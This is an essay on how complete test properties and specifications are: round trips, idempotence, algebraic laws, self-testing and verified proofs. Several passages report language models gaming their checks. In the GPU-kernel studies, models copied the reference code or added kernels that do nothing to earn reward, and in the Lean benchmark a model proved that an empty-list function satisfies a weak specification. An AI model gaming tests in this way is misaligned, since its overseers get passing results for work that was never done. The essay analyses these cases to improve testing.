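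This leaves 11<sup>11</sup> functions, or about 285 billion, one for each way of choosing 11 values. Only 11 of them are constant. The others include one that counts the 0s and one that returns 1 when the number of 1s is odd and 0 otherwise.

The tester needs one anchor per group, 11 in all, to determine the function completely. Without the invariance, the tester would need 1,024. A second anchor from the same group adds no information, and anchors from only ten groups still leave 11 functions, one for each possible value of the remaining group.

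The more inputs a relation links, the fewer anchors are needed. For whole numbers from −100 to 100, the squaring relation pairs each number with its negative and leaves zero by itself, so it only reduces the number of anchors from 201 to 101.

In the bit-counting example, a strict inequality also rules out far more functions than a non-strict one. Suppose a tester adds the relation that changing a 0 to a 1 never lowers the output. The values for the 11 groups must then stay level or rise as the number of 1s increases, which leaves 352,716 functions, including all 11 constants. If the output must instead rise strictly, only one function is left. Each group needs a higher value than the one before, and the program can return only 11 values, so the outputs must be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. If the program could also return 11, there would be 12 such functions.

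Checking every rearrangement of every input would be slow, so Gotlieb's method, Symmetric Testing, uses group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, to reduce the number of runs (*Exploiting Symmetries to Test Programs*, 2003). It generates inputs automatically and checks whether rearranging them affects the output as it should. It effectively found faults in altered versions of classic test programs.

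Jsoftware's *Essays/Symmetric Array* explains why checking two rearrangements can be enough. One shifts every item by one place, moving the item at the end to the other end, and the other swaps the last two items. Any rearrangement is a series of these two moves, so if neither ever changes the output, no rearrangement does. Checking this for the ten-bit function takes 2,048 comparisons, two for each string.

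The shortcut is a proof only if the tester checks every input, because getting from one order of the bits to another may involve several intermediate strings, and a random sample may miss some of them. Even a full check proves only that the output doesn't depend on the order of the bits, so all 285 billion functions that ignore the order would pass.

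## Why does returning the input satisfy idempotence and round-trip checks?

Some properties require that repeating an operation has no further effect, or that undoing it restores the original. A program that returns its input has no effect in the first place, so it satisfies them all. Three of these properties are common in testing:

- A function is *idempotent* if applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. A code formatter should be idempotent, because code that it has already formatted needs no more changes.
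- A function is *self-inverse* if applying it twice returns the original input, as reversing a list does.
- An encoder and a decoder satisfy the *round-trip* property if decoding an encoded value returns the original value. A serializer, which turns a program's data into text or bytes for storage, needs this property so that the program can load what it saved.

Substituting the identity function and a constant function into each equation shows which of them pass:

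| Property | Equation | Returns its input | Always returns `c` |
|---|---|---|---|
| idempotence | f(f(x)) = f(x) | x = x, passes | c = c, passes |
| self-inverse | f(f(x)) = x | x = x, passes | c = x, fails |
| round trip | decode(encode(x)) = x | x = x, passes | decode(c) = x, fails |

Constants fail the last two properties because one fixed value can't equal every possible `x`.

Adding a second property doesn't always exclude the identity function. Black, a formatter for Python code, checks that formatting its output again changes nothing and that the new code is equivalent to the old. According to Black's *The uncompromising code formatter*, equivalent code has effectively the same syntax tree, which represents the structure of a program without its layout. A formatter that always returned an empty file would pass the first check but fail the second. A formatter that never changed anything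 would pass both, because neither check tests whether the code ends up in the right style.

### Counting the functions that pass

On a set of four elements there are 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 functions, few enough to count how many satisfy each property.

Suppose `f` is idempotent and `y` is one of its outputs, so that y = f(x) for some `x`. Then f(y) = f(f(x)) = f(x) = y, so `f` leaves each of its outputs unchanged. Conversely, any function that leaves all its outputs unchanged is idempotent. To build one, choose `k` elements to leave unchanged, then send each of the other 4 − k elements to any of those `k`:

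| Unchanged elements (k) | Ways to choose them | Ways to send the rest | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 41. The four functions in the first row are the constants, and the one in the last row is the identity. A useful idempotent function, such as a formatter, usually lies between these extremes.

A self-inverse function either leaves each element where it is or swaps it with another. On a set of four elements, 10 functions are self-inverse. One swaps nothing, six swap one pair and three swap two pairs. Only the identity is also idempotent, because if f(f(x)) equals both f(x) and x, then f(x) = x. A function that satisfies both properties must therefore return its input unchanged.

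To pass the round-trip check, the encoder must give the four elements four different codes, or the decoder couldn't tell them apart. If there are only four codes, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such encoders. Each works with exactly one decoder, so 24 of the 65,536 possible pairs pass.

With a fifth code, 120 encoders are suitable, and each leaves one code unused. The decoder can return any of the four elements for that code, so 480 pairs pass. Real formats often contain many codes that the encoder never produces. Hypothesis' *Another invariant to test for encoders* therefore recommends testing the decoder on more than the encoder's output.

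Testers may be tempted to run the round trip backwards, decoding first and then encoding. Hypothesis's guide shows why correct code can fail this test. Its example is run-length encoding, which replaces each run of identical characters with the character and a count. The list ('0', 1), ('0', 1) decodes to "00", which the encoder then turns into ('0', 2). What should hold is that decoding and encoding a second time changes nothing more:

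```
encode(decode(encode(decode(s)))) == encode(decode(s))
```

If the encoder gives equal values equal codes, the check `encode(decode(encode(x))) == encode(x)` follows from the ordinary round trip, `decode(encode(x)) == x`, because the inner `encode` and the `decode` around it cancel out. The check then excludes no further encoder-decoder pairs. It can still expose an encoder that breaks this condition, for example by including a timestamp.

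### A compressor that doesn't shrink its input

In Wlaschin's *The Return of the Enterprise Developer From Hell* (F# for Fun and Profit), a malicious programmer's attempts at a run-length encoder include one that gives every character its own run with a count of 1. It encodes "aaab" as (a, 1), (a, 1), (a, 1), (b, 1) instead of (a, 3), (b, 1). This encoder is essentially the identity function in a longer notation, so decoding its output returns the original string, and it passes 10,000 round-trip tests.

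F# for Fun and Profit's *The EDFH is defeated once again* excludes this encoder by requiring runs to be maximal, meaning that neighbouring runs have different characters and every count is above zero. An encoder that always returns an empty list also meets this requirement, because it produces no runs to compare, but it fails the round trip. With the default generator, the encoder that counts only to 1 still passed 10,000 tests of the rule about neighbouring runs, because the random strings almost never contained the same character twice in a row.

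If the tester supplies the usual decoder, the two properties together are complete. The first run must use the string's first character. Its count can't be too large, or the decoded string would contain too many copies of that character. It can't be too small, or the next run would have to use the same character. The same argument applies to each later run.

But Wlaschin's specification lets the programmer write both functions, and Wlaschin invites readers to find a way to break it. One way, for strings of lowercase letters, is to alternate between `x` and `y` and use the count to store each letter's position in the alphabet:

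```
"aab"  ->  (x, 1), (y, 1), (x, 2)
```

The matching decoder ignores the `x` and `y` and turns each count back into a letter. The encoder and decoder pass the round-trip check and every run is maximal, but the encoder still produces one run per character, so a string of a thousand `a`s becomes a thousand runs.

For compressors in general, the checks lack a requirement that the output be smaller than the input, but no lossless compressor can meet that requirement for every input. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so a compressor that shrank all eight would have to give two of them the same code. In the widely used DEFLATE format, data grows by 5 bytes per 32-kilobyte block in the worst case, while English text usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3 (Deutsch, 1996, *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*).

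A tester could therefore require a sample of English text to shrink to half its size. A program that returns its input unchanged fails this check. A compressor that always returns an empty file passes it but fails the round-trip check.

A programmer who knows the sample in advance can still satisfy both properties by storing a copy of it in the decoder and having the encoder represent the whole text with a single byte. To prevent this, the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which compresses a billion bytes of Wikipedia, adds the size of the decompressor to the size of the compressed file, so moving the text into the decompressor gains nothing. Testing on fresh text would also expose the trick.

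### A cipher that doesn't hide its message

A cipher should let someone with the key recover the message:

```
for all key, message:
  decrypt(key, encrypt(key, message)) == message
```

A cipher that leaves the message unencrypted satisfies the round-trip property. Glenn and Kent (1998) define one in an internet standard, *The NULL Encryption Algorithm and Its Use With IPsec*. Their cipher returns its input, so that a receiver can check who sent the data without the data being encrypted. They state that it offers no confidentiality.

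Requiring the encrypted message to differ from the original would exclude a cipher that returns its input, but not one that flips every bit regardless of the key. Anyone could read that cipher's messages by flipping the bits back. A stronger requirement is *perfect secrecy*, which means that if the key is random, every message is equally likely to produce any given encrypted text, so an eavesdropper who sees the text learns nothing about the message.

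A constant function satisfies perfect secrecy because its output is the same for every message, but nobody can decrypt the output. The smallest possible cipher shows how secrecy and decryptability work together. Its key, message and output are one bit each, so there are four combinations of key and message and 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible encryption functions.

| Requirement | Functions that satisfy it |
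|---|---|
| someone with the key can recover the message | 4 |
| the output reveals nothing about the message | 6 |
| both | 2 |

In the four recoverable functions, each of the two keys either keeps the message bit or flips it. One of these is the identity, where both keys keep it. Of the six functions that reveal nothing, two are constants, one outputs the key, one outputs the key's opposite, and two keep the bit under one key and flip it under the other. Only the last two are also recoverable, and either would work as a cipher if the sender chose a new random key for every bit.

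Practical ciphers use one key for many bits, so they can't achieve perfect secrecy. Their designers aim instead for outputs that no feasible computation can connect to the message without the key. Running the cipher on test inputs can easily check the round trip, but it can't establish this kind of secrecy.

### An optimizer that returns the code unchanged

An optimizer rewrites a program to make it faster without changing its results. A test that checks only the results will accept an optimizer that returns every program unchanged. Requiring the new program to be faster rules out this optimizer, but the results must still be checked, because a test of speed alone would accept an optimizer that replaces every program with one that immediately returns a constant. Some programs are already as fast as possible, so the tester has to choose programs that can be made faster.

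In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models on this kind of task. Each model received a reference program written with the machine-learning library PyTorch and had to produce an equivalent GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus the reference's running time divided by the kernel's.

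An unchanged copy of the reference takes the same time to run, so it scores about 1.3 by this formula, while a correct new kernel that runs at half the speed scores only 0.8. In early experiments, smaller models frequently copied the reference or found other ways to call it. Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model can't write a correct kernel, the copies are probably the only answers that earn reward, so training strongly reinforces them.

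They switched to a more capable model, but it sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the compute-heavy ones in PyTorch. They then gave a score of 0 to any answer that contained PyTorch's functional operators.

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, found similar behaviour, including three ways of doing no useful work:

- calling the library's existing operation instead of writing a kernel
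- calling the existing operation and passing the result through a new kernel that only copies it
- adding a kernel that adds zeros to the data or multiplies it by ones

One of Tehrani and colleagues' checks traces the code to confirm that it can reach at least one new kernel. This excludes the first trick, but the other two can pass because a kernel that copies its input still counts. They therefore also had GPT-5 read each program and look for known and new tricks. Both checks have to examine the code because the outputs don't show whether a new kernel computed any of the result.

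Tehrani and colleagues report that some problems in the original version of KernelBench, the benchmark both groups built on, could be solved by filling the output with a constant. A fast program that does this passes both the correctness and speed checks. They removed these problems from the version they used.

### The faults that round-trip checks catch

The identity passes the round-trip check, but few other encoder-decoder pairs do. In the four-element example, 232 of the 256 encoders give two elements the same code. No decoder can recover both elements, so these encoders always fail. Each of the remaining 24 encoders passes with only one of the 256 decoders. The check therefore catches lost information and mismatched pairs, which are common faults in real code.

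Hypothesis' *The Encode/Decode invariant* tests a run-length encoder from Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to programming tasks. The test immediately finds that the encoder crashes on an empty string. The guide fixes this, then deliberately deletes the line that resets the count when the character changes. The test then fails on "110", which comes back as "1100". Similar tests found two bugs in the text encoding of Mercurial, a version-control system, and three in the web browser Qutebrowser that could have caused data loss.

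A round trip can also catch elaborate faults that other properties miss. Wlaschin's malicious programmer wrote a run-length encoder that satisfied four properties: it kept the characters in order of first appearance, gave neighbouring runs different characters, made the counts add up to the input's length, and reversed its output when the input was reversed. But it rearranged characters at both ends of some strings, so that "aabbccdd" decoded to "ababcdcd". The encoder passed 10,000 tests of the four properties but failed the round-trip check after two tests.

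A round-trip check can't detect a misunderstanding of the format that was built into both the encoder and the decoder. If both put the month before the day, every date comes back unchanged, but another program that expects the day first will read 3 April as 4 March. Testing the encoder on a few dates whose correct encodings are known would expose the mistake, as would decoding its output with an independently written program.

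## Which combinations of properties determine a function?

A complete specification determines a function. For sorting, it is enough to require that the output is in order and contains each element as many times as the input does. For other functions, a tester can define one standard output for each group of equivalent inputs, calculate each output from the outputs for smaller inputs, or combine algebraic laws with known answers. In each case, leaving out one small requirement lets wrong programs pass.

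### One standard form in each group

Many programs convert their input to a standard form. For example, a program that reduces fractions turns 6/8 into 3/4. Its output has to satisfy two properties:

```
for all x: equivalent(f(x), x)
for all x: normal(f(x))
```

The fractions a/b and c/d are equivalent if ad = bc. A fraction is in *normal form*, which here means lowest terms, if no whole number greater than 1 divides both its numerator and denominator.

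Equivalence sorts the inputs into groups, one of which contains 3/4, 6/8, 9/12 and so on. If every group contains exactly one normal form, the two properties are complete. This is because if `f` and `g` both satisfy them, then for any input `x`, f(x) and g(x) are both equivalent to `x`, so they are in the same group. Both are also normal forms, and the group has only one, so f(x) = g(x). A function that satisfies both properties exists, because each group has a normal form to return.

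Sorting fits this pattern. Two lists are equivalent if one is a permutation of the other, and the normal form is the ordered list.

Neither property is enough by itself. Suppose both parts of the fraction are whole numbers from 1 to 4, which gives 16 fractions in 11 groups:

| Properties | Functions that satisfy them |
|---|---|
| none | 16<sup>16</sup>, about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| output in lowest terms | 11<sup>16</sup>, about 4.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
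| output equivalent to the input | 4,096 |
| both | 1 |

Neither equivalence nor lowest terms determines the function on its own, because the identity function satisfies the first and a program that always returns 1/2 satisfies the second. Black's checks test equivalence but not a normal form, so the identity function would pass them too.

The pair also stops being complete if a group has two normal forms. If the numerator and denominator can be negative, 3/4 and −3/−4 are equivalent and both are in lowest terms. A program could then reduce 6/8 to 3/4 but 9/12 to −3/−4, and comparing the numerators and denominators of the results would wrongly suggest that the two fractions differ. Requiring a positive denominator leaves one normal form per group again.

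### Answering every question about the output

A set, in the mathematical sense, is fully described by its members. If a property settles, for every possible value, whether that value belongs to the output, only one output is possible. Braquehais and Runciman used this idea to specify a small library of set operations. Their first property for insertion required only that the new value be in the result:

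```
for all x, s: x in insert(x, s)
```

With four possible values there are 16 sets, and 8 of them contain the inserted value, so this property leaves 8 possible outputs for every input. The final version leaves one:

```
for all x, y, s: (x in insert(y, s)) == (x == y or x in s)
```

The weaker property specifies something that must be in the result but nothing that must be left out. Braquehais and Runciman made a similar mistake with a function that tests whether one set is contained in another. Their properties required the answer to be True in some cases but never required it to be False, so a function that always returned True would pass.

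The same gap can occur when a function has to list every solution to a problem. One of their functions lists all the ways to divide a set into non-empty parts that don't overlap. A program that lists only one valid division still passes a check that every listed division is valid. They closed this gap by requiring a division to be in the list if and only if it is valid.

### Calculating each output from smaller ones

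Some laws express the output for a large input in terms of the outputs for smaller inputs. If every input can be broken down in this way, the outputs for the smallest inputs determine all the others. Two properties of this kind specify a function `r` that reverses lists, where `++` joins two lists:

```
for all x:      r([x]) == [x]
for all xs, ys: r(xs ++ ys) == r(ys) ++ r(xs)
```

The proof goes from shorter lists to longer ones:

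1. If both lists in the second law are empty, r([]) = r([]) ++ r([]). The length of r([]) is therefore twice itself, so r([]) is empty.
2. The first law gives the output for every list of one item.
3. A longer list is its first item followed by a shorter list, so r([x] ++ ys) = r(ys) ++ [x]. If `r` reverses the shorter list correctly, it also reverses the longer one.

The table compares four programs:

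| Program | Output for [1, 2] | r([x]) = [x] | r(xs ++ ys) = r(ys) ++ r(xs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| returns its input | [1, 2] | yes | no |
| returns an empty list | [] | no | yes |
| reverses the list and repeats each item | [2, 2, 1, 1] | no | yes |
| correct reverse | [2, 1] | yes | yes |

Under the second law alone, the program can turn each item into any list, as long as it joins those lists in reverse order. The first law fixes which list each item becomes.

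F# for Fun and Profit tests reversal with a single law instead, in which an item added at the end of the input must appear at the front of the output:

```
for all xs, v: r(xs ++ [v]) == [v] ++ r(xs)
```

The identity function and the program that returns an empty list both fail this test. Wlaschin then asks readers, as an exercise, whether the malicious programmer can still write an implementation that passes.

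An incorrect program can satisfy the law because the law doesn't specify r([]). If r([]) is a list `c`, applying the law three times gives r([1, 2, 3]) = [3, 2, 1] ++ c. In general, `r` reverses its input and then appends `c`. For example, a program that appends [0] returns [3, 2, 1, 0] for [1, 2, 3] and satisfies the law on every input. Each choice of `c` gives a different function, so the law and the anchor r([]) = [] together determine `r`.

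The insertion law for sorting has the same gap. If `insert` places an item in front of the first item that is at least as large, the law is:

```
for all x, xs: sort([x] ++ xs) == insert(x, sort(xs))
```

Braquehais and Runciman found that a sort that appends the largest possible value to every output satisfies this law, although it is wrong on every input. FitSpec had reported the law as apparently complete because it tries only mutants that differ from the original on a few inputs. The law also allows other values for sort([]). For example, if sort([]) is [5], then sort([7, 2]) is [2, 5, 7]. Requiring sort([]) = [] again leaves only the correct function.

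One anchor is enough only if the law connects every input to it. Squaring satisfies f(x + 1) = f(x) + 2x + 1. Starting from f(0) = 0, this gives f(1) = 1, f(2) = 4 and so on, and working backwards gives the squares of negative numbers. For whole numbers from −100 to 100, this law therefore needs one anchor, whereas the relation f(−x) = f(x) needed 101. But if the law takes steps of two, f(x + 2) = f(x) + 4x + 4, the anchor f(0) = 0 determines the outputs only for even inputs. A program that returns x² for even x and x² + 5 for odd x would still pass.

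### What a generic type excludes

A program's type can serve as an anchor. A *generic* function works on lists of any type of item, such as numbers, words or emails, and receives no operations on the items themselves. So it can move, drop or repeat items, but it can't examine them or make new ones.

Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, showed how to derive a law from such a type without looking at the code. If `map(a, xs)` applies the function `a` to every item of a list, then every generic function `r` from lists to lists of the same type satisfies:

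```
for all a, xs: map(a, r(xs)) == r(map(a, xs))
```

For example, reversing a list of letters and then replacing each letter with its code gives the same result as replacing the letters first. A function that removes odd numbers breaks the law. Removing them from [1, 2, 3] and then adding 1 gives [3], but adding 1 first gives [2, 3, 4], and removing the odd numbers then leaves [2, 4]. The theorem covers only generic functions, and this one isn't generic because it has to examine the numbers.

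Wadler's law rules out the answer to Wlaschin's exercise. The law requires a generic function's output for an empty list of whole numbers to stay the same when 1 is added to each of its items. Only an empty list stays the same, so a generic function can't append [0] or any other fixed list of numbers. The same argument covers other types of item, and the single law for reversal is complete for generic functions.

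The type also rules out the sort that appends the largest value. Braquehais and Runciman's version works only for types that have a largest value, and its type includes that requirement. A generic sort that receives only a list and a way to compare two items has no such value to append.

ploeh blog's *Typing and testing problem 23* (2018) applies this reasoning to a function that selects random items from a list. Because the function is generic, every item it returns must come from the input, so the tutorial doesn't test for that. The type doesn't determine how many items the function returns, and returning none at all would also fit it.

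Generic types also greatly reduce the number of anchors. If a generic function turns the list of positions [0, 1, 2] into [2, 1, 0], it must reverse every list of three items. This follows from Wadler's law when `a` is the function that replaces each position with the item at that position. One test therefore covers all 16,777,216 lists of three bytes. Testing the list of positions for each length from 0 to 100 would prove that a generic reverse is correct for every list of up to 100 items.

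Bernardy, Jansson and Claessen (2010), in *Testing Polymorphic Properties*, extend this method to a large class of properties. For each property, they construct one type of item such that a function that is correct for that type is correct for all types. A message on the Haskell mailing list, *Testing polymorphic properties with QuickCheck*, illustrates the method with a law about reversing two joined lists. The generator produces lists of blanks, so only their lengths vary. The test then replaces each blank with a label that records which list it came from and its position there.

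These guarantees depend on the programming language. Wadler's strongest version assumes that every computation finishes. Without that assumption, a generic function could append an item whose computation never finishes, although a test that compared the whole lists would hang instead of passing. F# can also produce a default value for any type, which a malicious programmer could append.

### Algebraic laws and anchors

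F# for Fun and Profit suggests that one could define addition as anything that satisfies laws such as these:

```
for all x, y:    f(x, y) == f(y, x)
for all x, y, z: f(x, f(y, z)) == f(f(x, y), z)
for all x:       f(x, 0) == x
```

The first law is *commutativity* and the second is *associativity*. Together with the third, they exclude constants, but all three also hold for bitwise exclusive-or, which writes two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011, so the result is 110, which is 6 rather than the sum, 8. A program that returns the larger of its two inputs also satisfies all three laws on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on).

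Adding the anchor f(1, 1) = 2 excludes both of these programs, but others remain. One such program swaps the labels 3 and 4 wherever they occur in its inputs, adds the numbers, and then swaps the labels in the result, so it returns 4 for 1 + 2 and 3 for 2 + 2. It satisfies all three laws because it still performs addition, but with the labels of two numbers exchanged.

Such a relabelling is always possible when the laws mention only the function itself and a few constants. The constants have to keep their names, but every other value can swap names with another. To fix all the names, a law has to connect the function to something that already distinguishes them, such as counting up by one:

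```
for all x: f(x, 1) == x + 1
```

On the natural numbers, this law, associativity and f(x, 0) = x leave only addition. The proof works upwards from y = 0, where f(x, 0) = x gives the answer. If f(x, y) = x + y, then the next output follows:

```
f(x, y + 1) = f(x, f(y, 1))    by the counting law
            = f(f(x, y), 1)    by associativity
            = f(x, y) + 1      by the counting law
            = x + y + 1
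```

Neither commutativity nor f(x, 0) = x is needed. With y = 0, the first three lines give f(x, 1) = f(x, 0) + 1, so f(x, 0) must be x because f(x, 1) is x + 1. The three properties are therefore complete but not minimal.

Replacing associativity with commutativity would make the set incomplete. Wlaschin's malicious programmer writes an `add` that adds correctly when either number is below 10 and multiplies otherwise. It is commutative and handles 0 and 1 correctly, but it returns 100 for 10 + 10. The associativity test exposed it after 38 random inputs. `add(add(8, 2), 10)` returns 100, while `add(8, add(2, 10))` returns 20.

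For a function with few possible inputs, a single constant can be enough to fix the names. Braquehais and Runciman specified the logical operators `not` and `and` together, using laws such as these:

```
for all p: not(not(p)) == p
for all p: and(p, p) == p
for all p: and(p, not(p)) == False
```

There are 4 × 16 = 64 possible pairs of functions, and only one satisfies these laws. The first law makes `not` either the identity or true negation. If `not` were the identity, the second and third laws would require `and(True, True)` to be both True and False. So `not` must be negation. The second law then determines `and` for equal inputs, and the third determines it for unequal ones.

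The constant `False` in the third law distinguishes `and` from `or`. Without that law, `or` would satisfy the other two. Adding commutativity and associativity wouldn't help, because `or` satisfies those as well.

### Complete laws that random tests rarely break

A complete set of properties excludes every wrong program if the tester checks every input. If the tester checks only random inputs, a program can be wrong on half of the inputs and still almost always pass.

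The properties f(0) = 0 and f(x + 1) = f(x) + 3 completely determine the function that multiplies by 3, in arithmetic that wraps round at one million (so 999,999 + 1 = 0). A program that is correct below 500,000 but returns 7 too much from there on violates the second property only at x = 499,999 and x = 999,999, because its outputs still rise by 3 within each half. A run of 100 random tests misses both inputs about 99.98% of the time.

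The *additivity* law is much better at exposing this program:

```
for all x, y: f(x + y) == f(x) + f(y)
```

Errors in the three outputs rarely cancel. The program breaks this law for five-eighths of all pairs, so ten random pairs would almost certainly include a violation.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld built a method called *self-testing* on this fact. *Lecture 12* (Rubinfeld and Rawangwong, 2026) gives the main theorem in its current form. Let δ be the probability that the program breaks the additivity law on a random pair of inputs. If δ is less than 2/9, some function that obeys the law everywhere agrees with the program on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs. The theorem applies to any finite group, which is a finite set of values with a suitable form of addition, such as numbers that wrap round.

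The proof constructs that function from the program by majority vote. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, outline the argument:

1. For each input `u`, calculate f(u + v) − f(v) for every `v`, and let g(u) be the most common result.
2. If random pairs rarely break the law, an overwhelming majority of the votes for each `u` agree.
3. It follows that `g` obeys the additivity law on every input, and that `g` and `f` agree on most inputs.

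The limit of 2/9 can't be raised. In Don Coppersmith's example, a function returns 0 for multiples of 3, 1 for numbers one above a multiple of 3, and −1 for the rest. It violates the law for exactly 2/9 of pairs, but the closest additive function, which always returns 0, agrees with it on only a third of inputs.

The theorem also determines how many tests a tester needs. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved, according to Bellare and colleagues, that a program that differs from every additive function on at least a fraction x of inputs breaks the law for at least 2x/9 of pairs. A later analysis raised this bound to 3x − 6x<sup>2</sup>, with a minimum of 2/9 once x reaches 1/4. If a program differs on at least 1% of inputs, it fails at least 0.22% of tests by the first bound and 2.94% by the second. To catch such a program with 99% probability, a tester would need about 2,070 tests under the first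 bound and 155 under the second.

Additivity doesn't specify which additive function the program should compute. With wraparound at one million, there are a million additive functions, one for each multiplier from 0 (the zero function) to 999,999. The anchor f(1) = 3 would single out the right one if the program obeyed additivity everywhere. But a program that returns 0 for every input except 1, where it returns 3, passes the anchor and breaks additivity for only about three pairs in a million.

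Self-testing therefore adds a second random test, which *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) calls the neighbor test. In this example, it checks the earlier law f(x + 1) = f(x) + 3 at random inputs. The program that returns mostly zeros fails it almost every time. The additivity test is still needed to catch the program that is wrong on half its inputs.

Warmbrand gives the number of tests needed for multiplication with wraparound. The tester should accept programs that are wrong on at most 1 input in 864, reject those that are wrong on at least 1 in 16, and make either mistake at most 1% of the time. This takes about 6,900 additivity tests and 192 neighbor tests, which together run the program about 21,000 times. A program with an error rate between the two limits may pass or fail.

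The tester can also get correct answers from a program that is only mostly correct. To find f(x) for an additive function, the tester picks a random y and adds the program's outputs for y and x − y. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong show that if the program is right on 7/8 of inputs, each sum is right with probability at least 3/4. Repeating this with new random values of y and taking the most common answer makes an error as unlikely as the tester wants, even if the program's own output for x is always wrong.

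### An anchor inside the law

Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers*, test a program `P` that multiplies n-bit numbers by a known number `b`. Here the outputs are ordinary whole numbers and don't wrap round. The tester picks two random inputs and, if their sum is too large, brings it back into range:

```
if x1 + x2 <  2^n: P(x1) + P(x2) == P(x1 + x2)
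if x1 + x2 >= 2^n: P(x1) + P(x2) == P(x1 + x2 − 2^n) + b * 2^n
```

The tester can calculate b × 2<sup>n</sup> without multiplying, by writing `n` zeros after `b` in binary. The second line uses this known answer for about half of all random pairs, so a program that always returns 0 soon fails unless `b` is 0.

If the law holds for every pair, the program is correct on every input. Let e(x) = P(x) − bx be the program's error:

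1. Subtracting the correct products from either line leaves e(x<sub>1</sub>) + e(x<sub>2</sub>) = e(s), where `s` is the sum after any wraparound.
2. With both inputs equal to 0, this gives e(0) + e(0) = e(0), so e(0) = 0.
3. Adding `x` to itself until there are 2<sup>n</sup> copies wraps round to 0, so 2<sup>n</sup> × e(x) = e(0) = 0. The error is therefore 0 for every `x`.

The last step fails if the outputs also wrap around, because a nonzero error can then add up to zero. Warmbrand's tester for ordinary multiplication therefore omits the neighbor test, while the one for multiplication with wraparound includes it.

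Devadas and Rubinfeld's analysis uses about 1,200 checks of random splits and 96 checks that P(x) + P(2<sup>n</sup> − x) equals b × 2<sup>n</sup>. Together, these checks run the program about 3,800 times and reject it with probability at least 3/4 if it is wrong on an eighth of inputs.

### Comparing with a trusted program

A tester who already has a correct program for the same task can use the simplest complete specification of all:

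```
for all x: f(x) == reference(x)
```

This property determines every row of the table directly, so it needs no proof of completeness. It also exposes errors faster than self-testing. If a program is wrong on an eighth of inputs, 11 random comparisons with the reference will catch it with probability above 3/4.

Like Hughes's second reversing function, a reference implementation takes work to write and may repeat the first program's mistakes. F# for Fun and Profit adds that the tester then has two implementations to maintain. A faulty reference specifies the wrong function, as a mistaken anchor does.

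A tester can also be too fast to include a reference. Devadas and Rubinfeld's own calculations take time proportional to the number of digits, and they knew of no multiplication method that fast. Warmbrand requires every self-tester to run faster than any correct program for the function, so the tester can't just compute the answer again.

A reference is most useful when it is simple and slow and the program under test is complicated and fast. On short lists, a tester could check a new sorting program against one that tries every permutation. The reference for a route planner could list every path through a small network and pick the shortest.

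If several paths tie for shortest, the tester can instead require that the new program's path start and end in the right places, follow real links and have the same length as the reference program's path. Every shortest path has these properties, and no other path does.

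## Does a machine-checked proof close the gap?

A machine-checked proof shows that a program satisfies its specification on every valid input, including those that no test tried, but it doesn't make an incomplete specification complete. If a sorting specification allows an empty list as the output for every input, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved correct.

### What a verifier proves

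A *program verifier* checks a proof that a program meets its specification. Much of the research with language models uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier; Verus, which verifies Rust programs; or Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language.

In Dafny, the programmer writes the precondition after `requires` and the postcondition after `ensures`. Dafny turns the claim that the code meets them into logical formulas, which it sends to an automatic solver. The programmer usually has to add hints, such as a *loop invariant*, which is a condition that holds before a loop starts and after every pass through it. Verus works in much the same way. In Lean, whoever writes the proof spells out its steps, and Lean checks each one.

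A proof covers inputs that random tests almost never reach. For example, the faulty program for multiplying by 3 breaks `f(x + 1) = f(x) + 3` at only two of its million inputs. A verifier must prove the property for every `x`, including those two, so no valid proof exists.

A proof can succeed for a wrong program if the property itself allows that program. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Dafny method that should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0, so Dafny verifies a program with the single line `result := 0`. If the ladder's only rung is at a height of 463 and a step can be at most 1, this program returns 0, but the right answer is 462.

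Experts leave such gaps too. The specification of IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny, didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Silva and colleagues recount that other researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification. They also cite IronSpec, a tool that found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. Each bug let an incorrect program pass verification.

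### A proof that the empty list is sorted and deduplicated

The sort-and-deduplicate task in *A benchmark for vericoding* has the number LC0033. For an input list `l`, its specification amounts to two conditions:

```
for all x: (x in result) == (x in l and count(x, result) == 1)
ordered(result)
```

A language model wrote a function that returns an empty list for every input and proved in Lean that the function meets both conditions. The proof takes only a few lines. No value is in an empty list, so the left side of the first condition is always false. Every value's count is 0, so the right side is also always false, and the condition holds. The second condition holds because an empty list is sorted.

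Many other outputs pass for the same reason. Suppose the result contains some of the input's distinct values, once each and in ascending order:

1. If `x` is in the result, then it is also in the input and its count is 1. Both sides are true.
2. If `x` is not in the result, its count is 0. Both sides are false, even if `x` is in the input.

The error is that `count(x, result) == 1` can be true only if `x` is already in the result, so the condition never forces the program to include a value it left out. It does rule out the other errors, because an invented or repeated value makes the left side true and the right side false.

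The task file contains the example [5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123], which has six distinct values. The specification lets the output include or omit each of them, so it allows 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 outputs, of which only [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123] is right. For a list with 20 distinct values, it allows 1,048,576. The file gives the right answer for the example in a comment, which Lean ignores. Checking it as an anchor would have exposed the program that returns an empty list.

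The corrected specification states how often each value must occur:

```
for all x: count(x, result) == (1 if x in l else 0)
ordered(result)
```

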